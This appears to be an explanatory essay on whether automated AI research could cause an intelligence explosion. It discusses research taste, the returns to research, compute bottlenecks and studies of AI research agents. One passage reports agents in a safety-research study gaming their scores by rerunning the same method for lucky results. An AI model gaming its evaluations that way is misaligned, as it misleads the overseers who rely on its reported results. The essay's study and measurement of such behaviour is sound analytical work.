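If AI makes the engineers ten times as fast, they could build 2,000 experiments, but the chips can still run only 100, so the laboratory still gets five successes. If the researchers instead get better at ranking ideas, so that 10% of the ones they test work, the laboratory gets ten successes.

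The result reverses if engineering time is scarce. Suppose the laboratory has compute for 1,000 experiments but its engineers can build only 100. If the engineers worked ten times as fast, the laboratory could test every idea on the list and find all 50 that work.

| Change | Successes if compute is scarce | Successes if engineering is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Engineers ten times as fast | 5 | 50 |
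| Ranking doubles the success rate | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 50 |

In the bottom right cell, better ranking adds nothing because the laboratory can already test every idea it has. It would need better ideas to make further progress.

Better decisions can also let a laboratory run more experiments. Suppose the researchers learn to recognize a failing experiment a quarter of the way through and stop it. The compute needed for 100 full experiments is then enough for about 350. The engineers have time to build only 200, so the laboratory gets about 10 successes. If AI also makes the engineers fast enough to build all 350, the laboratory gets about 17 successes, or about 14 if the researchers wrongly stop one good idea in five.

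Automating engineering tends to move a laboratory from the right-hand column to the left-hand one. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, better coding matters less and less as compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. The group adds that a laboratory with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute, which would itself be a choice of research direction.

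### The Tastularity argument

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* suggests that research taste, the skill of choosing what to research, could rise far above the human level. A commenter posted the argument in a LessWrong thread by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

The commenter guesses that the very best researchers have about ten times as much taste as those at the 90th percentile, meaning they learn about ten times as much from each experiment. Yet the two groups have almost the same brain size, genes and experience. If such small differences have such large effects, a population trillions of times larger would probably contain people with far better taste than anyone alive. AI systems can differ from human brains much more than people do from one another, so they could be better still.

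A researcher with good enough taste could work out the next design from experiments others have already done. The commenter then asks what would happen if AI research doubled an AI system's taste and the improved system achieved the next doubling in less time. If each doubling kept taking less time than the last, taste would grow explosively, a scenario called the "Tastularity".

The argument makes a good case that research taste could improve beyond the human level. It is much weaker on how quickly AI could get there, and the commenter only asks whether the doublings would accelerate. The tenfold gap is also a guess. Leading researchers often have more compute, stronger colleagues and some luck, so differences in their achievements may overstate differences in taste.

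The person who replied accepted part of the argument. Their best guess was that, with taste included, AI research labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency to the power of 1.3 instead of 1.0. A tenfold efficiency gain would then multiply AI research labour by 20 instead of ten. In the growth equation, this would lower the returns to research needed for acceleration from 1 to about 0.77. But the respondent had no strong view on the size of taste's effect.

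They also suggested training an AI system's taste by having it practise predicting the results of tens of thousands of experiments, far more than a person could study. A laboratory could then skip the experiments whose results the system could predict with confidence.

### When taste alone would be enough

The AI Futures model quantifies this idea by first estimating when AI will be able to replace a company's entire coding staff. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the taste of the best human researcher, at which point AI can do all AI software research. After that, the model allows for a *taste-only singularity*, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, without more compute or better coding.

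Suppose research effort in the growth equation is proportional to taste, and each doubling of technology (A) doubles taste m times. Each doubling of technology also makes further progress 2^β times as hard, so progress accelerates if m is greater than β. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

In the model's median case, m is about 0.25 and β is about 0.32. Each doubling of technology improves taste by about 19%, but keeping the same pace then requires about 24% more research effort. Taste therefore improves slightly too slowly to keep up, and each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% each one takes less than 70% as long as the one before.

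These results depend on how much more valuable the best researcher's experiments are than the median researcher's, and on how quickly AI's research taste improves as AI technology advances. Nobody has measured either quantity well. AI Futures Project estimated the second from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives newer estimates from the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. Lifland and Halstead drew on a forthcoming evaluation of AI research taste. The last column of the table is a rough calculation that changes only these two quantities and assumes the 2025 median case used Lifland's earlier values.

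| Estimate | Best researcher compared with the median | Rate at which AI taste improves | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, earlier | 3.7× | 2.1 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 4× | 2.3 | 7% longer |
| Halstead | 4.35× | 2.69 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 4× | 3 | 11% shorter |

People who disagree only modestly can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether taste alone causes an explosion. The Tastularity argument assumes a much larger gap between researchers. If the best researcher were ten times as good as the median one and the improvement rate were 2.1, each doubling would take about 18% less time than the last.

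Better taste adds to the effect of other improvements even without a taste-only singularity. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement takes effect. The August update added this delay to the full model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Clark's case for methodical engineering

Others doubt that AI progress depends so heavily on exceptional judgement. In *Automating AI Research*, the May 2026 issue of his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggests that AI research is mostly like building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity.

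In Clark's account, researchers take a system that works, train it with more data or compute, fix what breaks and scale it up again. Ideas that change the whole field are rare. Much of the remaining work is running known experiments with different settings, and AI can choose which settings to vary. Clark concludes that AI could push itself forward even if it were relatively uncreative. He puts the chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

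However, he thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, and that progress would be slower without novel insights. He also thinks it is unclear how much of AI research, as opposed to AI engineering, AI can automate. But he expects that models may become creative enough to replace human researchers if current trends continue, so his forecast does not rest entirely on methodical work.

Clark's argument therefore supports the view that the loop could run without much originality. It does not show that the loop would accelerate, and his remark about speed fits the claim that explosive progress depends on choosing research directions well.

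His account also relies on growing inputs. Self-sustaining acceleration has to continue with a fixed stock of chips, so a laboratory could not keep buying compute to scale up its models. More efficient software would free some compute for larger experiments, but the laboratory would first have to discover the efficiency gains.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects scaling to matter less in future. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026. If he is right, Clark's description fits the recent past better than the years ahead.

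### Where past gains came from

The history of language models is a partial test of how much the choice of research direction matters. Methodical work could achieve much of the progress if most of the gains came from many small improvements, but finding and backing the right idea would matter more if they came from a few large ones.

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular changes. They trained small models, removed or replaced one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference.

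They then compared how performance improves with more compute in the LSTM, a leading language model architecture before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. In the small experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 to 29 times as much compute to reach the same performance, depending on the performance level. Extrapolating to the amount of compute used in 2023 gave a factor of 352.

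| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the smaller changes in the estimate | 2.6× | 12% |

The gains multiply to about 3,360. The shares are on a logarithmic scale, so they reflect how many doublings each change contributed. One new architecture contributed about six times as many doublings as all the smaller changes together.

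The Transformer became so valuable only because developers trained much larger models. Choosing it and scaling it both contributed, and the percentages cannot separate the two, so they support the importance of research direction less than they seem to. The second change, in how to divide compute between model size and data, fits Clark's description better. Researchers in 2020 had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, partly because they drew conclusions from small experiments. Careful measurements in 2022 showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

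The same results show why ranking ideas is hard. A method that becomes extremely valuable at large scale may look only moderately useful in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even do worse at first. A laboratory that ranks ideas by a single small experiment could therefore reject the best one.

Yet their method suggests a way around this. None of their models had more than 30 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), tiny by modern standards. They could still detect the Transformer's growing advantage because they measured how quickly each architecture improved with more compute, instead of comparing the two at one size. Knowing what to measure can therefore replace some large-scale experiments, as the Tastularity argument predicts, though here the researchers already knew which architecture had proved better.

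The 352-fold figure comes from extending trends in small models across a huge range of compute, so a small error in the slope would change it considerably. Gundlach and colleagues note that better tuning might have improved the LSTM. Their experiments also leave out data selection and any developments since 2023.

Better training data may have contributed more to AI progress than better models. Patel and Han (2026) reach this conclusion in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by comparing improvements in models since GPT-2 with improvements in data, such as better ways to filter web text. They warn that it would be naive to conclude that work on models was unimportant. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI also considers it possible that better data explains most past software progress. This explanation would strengthen Clark's case, because filtering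 data involves many modest decisions whose results researchers can test.

### Whether enough students could match Alec Radford

Tadepalli compares first-year students with Alec Radford. Whether a large number of those students could make up for not having a great researcher like him depends partly on what is scarce.

Suppose 1% of the students' experiments succeed, compared with 20% of a leading researcher's. With plenty of compute, the students can run 2,000 experiments and match the 20 successes that the researcher gets from 100. If compute allows only 100 experiments, the students get about one success, no matter how many students there are.

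Counting successes also overstates what the students achieved if their successes are small. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total gain was 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. Small improvements can overlap, so finding many of them may add less than their separate gains suggest.

The students could instead pool their judgement by voting on which of two ideas is better. If each student is right 55% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of 101 students is right about 84% of the time, and that of 1,001 students about 99.9% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem.

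The theorem is a poor fit for copies of one AI model because they share training and tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies might judge little better than one. Voting can also make judgments worse. If most voters underrate unusual ideas, so that each is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time.

Making many attempts helps more when answers are easy to check. Clark describes a project in which mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. The team didn't need to predict which problems the model could solve because it could try them all. A laboratory can likewise test many small changes to a program, but it can't test hundreds of ideas that each need a large training run.

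### Leaving only the broadest decisions to people

People might still direct research without slowing it much if they made only a few broad decisions and left the rest to AI. Anthropic's April 2026 project on AI safety gives some support for this, because AI agents designed its experiments and developed methods that beat a baseline designed by people. Clark notes that the work was small-scale and that the methods did not yet carry over to a production model.

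The estimate by Gundlach and colleagues includes two very large changes between 2017 and 2023. By a rough calculation, if people had spent an extra month considering each one, they would have added less than 3% to those six years.

If AI made research 50 times as fast, six years of progress would take about six weeks, with a decision of this size every three weeks. If all work stopped while people made each decision, taking a month per decision would more than double the total time, and taking three days would add about 14%. The delay could be shorter because agents could continue with other work while they waited.

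Poor decisions between human reviews could waste much more work. At 50 times the normal speed, agents would do about four years' worth of research in a month. If they pursued a bad idea and could not recognize that it was failing, they might lose most of that effort before anyone intervened. People would also have to understand four years of results each month to choose the next direction well. They would probably rely on AI to summarize the results and suggest options, which would give AI a large influence over decisions that people still formally made.

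AI must therefore be good at most of the smaller decisions, including which experiments to run and when to stop them, before people can limit themselves to the broad ones without slowing progress much.

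## How well AI systems choose research directions

Researchers have begun to test directly how well AI systems make these smaller decisions. The systems do well when people give them a goal and an automatic score, but much worse when they must also judge what would count as a good answer.

### Finding a method for a fixed target

Anthropic's April 2026 safety project is an early example of the easier case. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude agents to find a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute.

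In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It covered ten ways models misbehave, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), and used three to five benchmarks for each. Five Claude agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received a score. It could also see what the other agents had tried.

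For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which experienced safety researchers proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for proposals from six researchers. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so the averages exaggerate their lead over a good researcher. The researchers also had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

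Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed a person to give them a research direction. Thirty runs began from a researcher's idea, and in another thirty the agents chose their own starting point. Both groups did about equally well, and the team suggests that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

That covers only a narrow kind of guidance. An agent could drop the human idea after giving it a fair try, and all the agents read the same survey of published methods. They mostly refined those methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used one known technique. People had already set the direction of the search by choosing the problems and benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks mattered because when agents optimized for only one benchmark, their methods did not generalize.

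### Automated experiment loops

Other developers have built similar loops for improving AI capabilities. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it and checks the result. The agent tries to improve a fixed measure of training loss (the model's prediction error) or efficiency.

*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a loop for post-training a 30-billion-parameter model. In each round, eight agents work in parallel. One runs an unchanged baseline to measure how much results vary by chance, and seven explore different changes to the training recipe and data. The agents launch the jobs, fix failures and evaluate the resulting models, but they start from a training setup that human operators have audited, and they do not choose the target. The loop did reverse its strategy without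 being told to, which suggests that agents can change course when results give them a clear reason.

Most such loops follow a search procedure that people wrote. *FreeEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) lets an AI system control that procedure as well. The system improves the prompts, skills and workflows of other AI agents. It picks its own tests, decides when it has enough evidence about a candidate, drops the weaker candidates and chooses when to end the search. On agents it had not worked on before, the skills it learned from experience improved its results by 6.9 points over the skill it started with.

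| System | What people fixed | What AI chose |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | The measure of success and the small model to train | Changes to the training code |
| *A-Evolve-Training* | The audited training setup | Training recipes and data |
| FreeEvolve, by Kong and colleagues | The goal, the evaluator, the data and the resource limits | Tests, candidates and when to stop |
| Safety agents, by Chen and colleagues | The problems, the benchmarks and the training time | Training methods and data |

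FreeEvolve automates much of what a research lead does when allocating compute and ending failing projects. But a research lead rarely has an evaluator that returns a reliable score for each option.

### Two research questions without an automatic score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a score, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then reviewed its work.

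Automatically scored benchmarks and anonymous peer review both have weaknesses as tests of AI research ability. A benchmark with an automatic score leaves out much of the judgement that open-ended research needs. Peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

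One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data and can become less accurate when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed in harmless ways, and to show why the model's internal workings made this possible.

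Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and its task was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had $3,000 for AI usage, a separate budget for GPUs, and six days, including a one-day extension. It could search the web, run experiments, delegate work to other agents and ask AI reviewers to criticize its drafts.

The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN |
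|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves, including a missing directory that kept crashing four rented GPU machines. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

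The reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents then had trouble deciding which hypotheses deserved more work.

The agent studying personality traits planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods. It tried one, saw some positive results, and settled on it after five hours without testing the others. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments with artificial changes to the data. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a new approach. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internals could not provide the advantage it was looking for. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

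The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses and gave up too easily, so they discarded the most interesting ones first and ended up with weaker ones. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. In its final review of the TabPFN paper, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not prove that nothing would work. But its reviews mixed the most serious faults with many small ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again, even though both had spent less than half of their AI budget.

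### What the shadow evaluations can establish

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also coauthored the evaluation and already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approaches. Such a preference probably does not explain the scores, because the papers had clear faults, such as conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and both exceeded the conference's page limit.

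The original papers took months of work, so the comparison does not show how the agents would do against a person given six days. The agents also had no option to report failure, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a paper with a negative result. However, a good researcher with four days left would probably have tried something else first.

The software that ran the agents might have held them back too. A bug forced it to restart one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and each restart lost some of the agent's working context. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real dataset to work with, an improvement on the earlier run. But it explored for too long, spending its whole AI budget in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left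 to test its best candidate properly. The first two agents had explored too little, so none of the three divided its resources well.

Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores may understate what AI can do now. Even at the time of the study, Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research. More reasoning helped, since trial runs without the extra reasoning produced work so poor that the team did not send it to the reviewers.

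The core team discloses that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Two of its members, Kapoor and Narayanan, argue for this view in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They expect AI to speed up work with clear scores, such as making models more efficient, but do not think this will lead to explosive progress. The shadow evaluations cannot establish that it won't. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. If Clark is right that most AI development is methodical, agents could fail at NeurIPS papers and still do most of the work a laboratory needs.

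People also chose both research questions, so the study tested only how well agents choose approaches and experiments.

### Picking the next step

Anthropic has compared Claude with Anthropic researchers on much smaller decisions. The company looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the investigation.

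Various Claude models saw a person's work session up to a certain point and proposed what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had gone wrong, so these win rates don't measure how the models compare with typical human decisions. When it also ran the test on 127 moments where the person's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge did not simply favour Claude's answers.

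Together, the two sets give a rough idea of how Mythos Preview compares with the researchers overall. If it wins 64% of the time when the person chose badly and 20% when the person chose well, people would have to choose badly about 68% of the time for it to win half of all comparisons. Anthropic's researchers probably choose badly less often than that, so these figures do not show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did.

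The win rates are better evidence that Claude is improving, since every model was tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, each win rate is uncertain by eight or nine percentage points either way, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Claude could often improve on a researcher's detour, while the agents in the shadow evaluations could not get out of their own, possibly because Claude judged the researchers' sessions from the outside. The AI reviewers of the agents' papers also saw the work from outside, and they found many of the serious faults. If so, a laboratory might get better decisions by letting a separate AI system, rather than the agent working on a project, decide whether to stop or restart it. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this arrangement. Their agents could have handed the problem to a new agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts,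 but they rarely did.

Choosing a good next test for a crashing training run is also a much smaller decision than whether to spend another month on a line of research. Anthropic's judge could evaluate whether a step had helped using evidence from the same session.

### Who sets the agenda at AI companies

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. Its "automated research intern" can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

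People still set the research priorities at OpenAI. By mid-August, its researchers were running agents for a combined 3.1 workdays per human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that this figure measures how long the agents run, not how long a person would have needed to do the same work.

The intern has nevertheless left each researcher with more results to interpret and more possible next steps to choose from. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.

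The same division of labour seems to hold across the industry. In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors (*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, RAND). Their finding covers only disclosed systems, and they note that AI companies do not systematically report how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of a new model's improvement comes from ideas that AI proposed. Those two figures would show a shift in who directs research much sooner than an announcement would.

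### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, before these systems existed. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

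Two of them thought the bottleneck was validation, because AI can easily produce many ideas but has trouble telling which are good. One PhD student explained that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize the valuable ones, and AI models tend to learn what is typical in their training data rather than what is exceptional. The shadow evaluations fit this view well, since the agents' first ideas impressed the reviewers but their later choices did not.

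Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers see unreleased systems but have a stake in their success, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the difference. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and the sample was not random.

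Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The comparison offers some support for optimism, because people also used to doubt that AI could learn to explain jokes. However, a choice of research direction takes longer to check than an explanation of a joke, which a reader can judge in seconds.

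### Why slow results make good choices harder to learn

With quick scores, an AI agent can try many options and keep the best, as in the project on Erdős's problems. Developers can also train a model on the results so that it makes better choices next time.

Trying many options becomes impractical when each one takes months. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study made about 150 attempts on each problem, each with half an hour of training. If each attempt had required a three-month training run, five agents working in parallel would have needed seven and a half years. They would have had to rely on their judgement to choose a few methods to try.

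Slow results also make that judgement harder to train. Suppose 10% of experiments succeed when ideas are ranked one way, and 15% succeed when they are ranked a better way. A laboratory would need about 1,400 experiments, half with each approach, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it ran ten at a time, this would take about three days with half-hour experiments and 35 years with three-month experiments. After 35 years, the field might have changed too much for the result to apply.

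Long delays also make it harder to tell why a project succeeded. If a model turns out well after six months, the reason could be the original idea, the data, a later fix or extra compute. When an agent changes one line of training code and reruns the same test, the cause of any difference is much clearer.

Chen and colleagues, who work on AI safety, worry that their field could advance more slowly than AI capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. Some harmful behaviour may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe it reliably.

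A laboratory can try to replace the slow result with a quick substitute, such as a small experiment that predicts how a method will perform at full scale. AI agents could then search for methods that do well on the substitute, but they may find methods that do well only there. In Chen and colleagues' study, the most common form of cheating was rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. This was rare, and no reported result came from those runs. But a laboratory that used noisy substitutes to allocate large amounts of compute could waste much of it on methods that scored well by luck.

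AI reviewers are another possible substitute. If a reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its judgements to train agents to make better choices without waiting months for the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this because the agents' own AI reviewer consistently rejected the two papers the agents wrote. But both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of the same papers, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

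## Limits that remain when the whole chain is automated

Suppose developers overcome slow feedback, and AI matches the best human researchers at every step of the research chain, including the choice of direction. An explosion would still not be certain, because ideas would keep getting harder to find, experiments would need compute and data, and new models would take time to train.

### A laboratory staffed by its own software

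In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen to such a laboratory if it never got another chip. Any acceleration would have to come from better software. The amount of research labour then depends on how much compute the laboratory has and how efficiently its AI researchers use it:

AI labour = compute × efficiency

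With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers.

Their simplest example measures research in papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though AI does all the work and the number of AI researchers keeps doubling.

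But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half with each doubling, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

Progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, which means that r, the returns to research, must exceed 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the two cases that Eth and Davidson work through and the borderline case between them, all with a first doubling that takes a month.

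| Doubling of efficiency | Days if r = 0.7 | Days if r = 1 | Days if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 41 | 30 | 19 |
| 3 | 55 | 30 | 12 |
| 4 | 74 | 30 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 30 | 4.8 |
| Total | 300 | 150 | 73 |

When r is 3, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 81 days, although physical limits would bring r down before then. When r is 0.7, the loop is too weak to sustain itself and progress slows, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold, or roughly five doublings, in ten months. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that efficiency was doubling about every six months. At that pace, five doublings would take two and a half years.

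Both cases depend on that first one-month doubling, which assumes a sudden increase in the research workforce. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. But the first AI systems to match human researchers might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, and progress would start more slowly.

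In another respect, the model may underestimate AI progress. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, because its AI researchers become cheaper to run but no more intelligent. A real laboratory could make them both cheaper and more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can measure r in a fully automated laboratory, because none exists. Researchers can instead compare how fast software improved in the past with how fast human research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected Epoch AI's central estimates for several fields.

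| Field | What improved | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Efficiency of chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources | Efficiency of the algorithms | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Compute needed to train a system to a given standard | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once | Efficiency of the algorithms | 3.5 |

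A fully automated laboratory would slow down if AI research is like chess programming, but would probably accelerate if it is like image recognition. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant field in the table, but its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which is compatible with either outcome. They add that preliminary, internal work by Epoch AI gives an estimate for language models that is at least as high.

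The image-recognition figure also measures the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. It leaves out gains from techniques applied after the main training, and improvements that let AI do something new. Eth and Davidson think accounting for either omission might double r, and their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. They then halve that range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical gains came while researchers were also getting more compute.

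Cunningham and colleagues use growth rates that count compute as part of research effort, which gives an r of about 1. The other rates of algorithmic progress they list for leading models would give values from 0.83 to 2.1. Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns, 1.07, falls within that range. Because these estimates fall on both sides of 1, they don't settle whether a fully automated laboratory would speed up or slow down.

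Whatever r is today, it must fall to zero once software is as good as physics allows. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to lie just above human level. They expect developers to train the first fully automated AI researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, which suggests that software will still have plenty of room to improve.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

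A fixed stock of chips limits both the number of AI researchers and the experiments they can run, so a million of them might have to wait for the same few training runs.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models research effort as a combination of labour and compute for experiments. Here σ measures how easily one can replace the other, whereas in earlier sections it described substitution between two research tasks. Whether full automation leads to an explosion depends heavily on the value of σ between labour and compute.

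| σ between labour and compute | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's share of research effort above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas that get easier to find as technology advances |

In the middle case, if labour contributes a third of research effort, r must exceed 3. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last row implausible, because it would allow a fixed number of human researchers to cause an explosion without AI.

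The estimates of σ come from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During this period, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should respond by using much more compute per employee. When σ is 2.58, for example, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use six times as much per employee. When σ is 0, compute per employee doesn't change.

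Their first calculation treats all research compute alike and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, AI labour could make up for scarce compute, and an r above 1 would be enough for an explosion.

The second calculation assumes that useful experiments must grow in size along with the company's largest models, so it counts how many experiments near that size a company can afford. This gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments.

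A simplified case shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, while a company's largest models and its research compute per employee both grow a hundredfold. The company bought far more compute as it became cheaper, which suggests that compute can replace labour. But each experiment near the size of its largest model now costs ten times as much, and the company still runs as many per employee as before, which suggests that it needs them.

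Whitfill and Wu do not know which calculation is right. Controlling for the size of the training runs changes the result, which should not happen if the first calculation is right. The second relies more heavily on poor data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This effectively assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so the data can hardly show how companies respond when that number changes.

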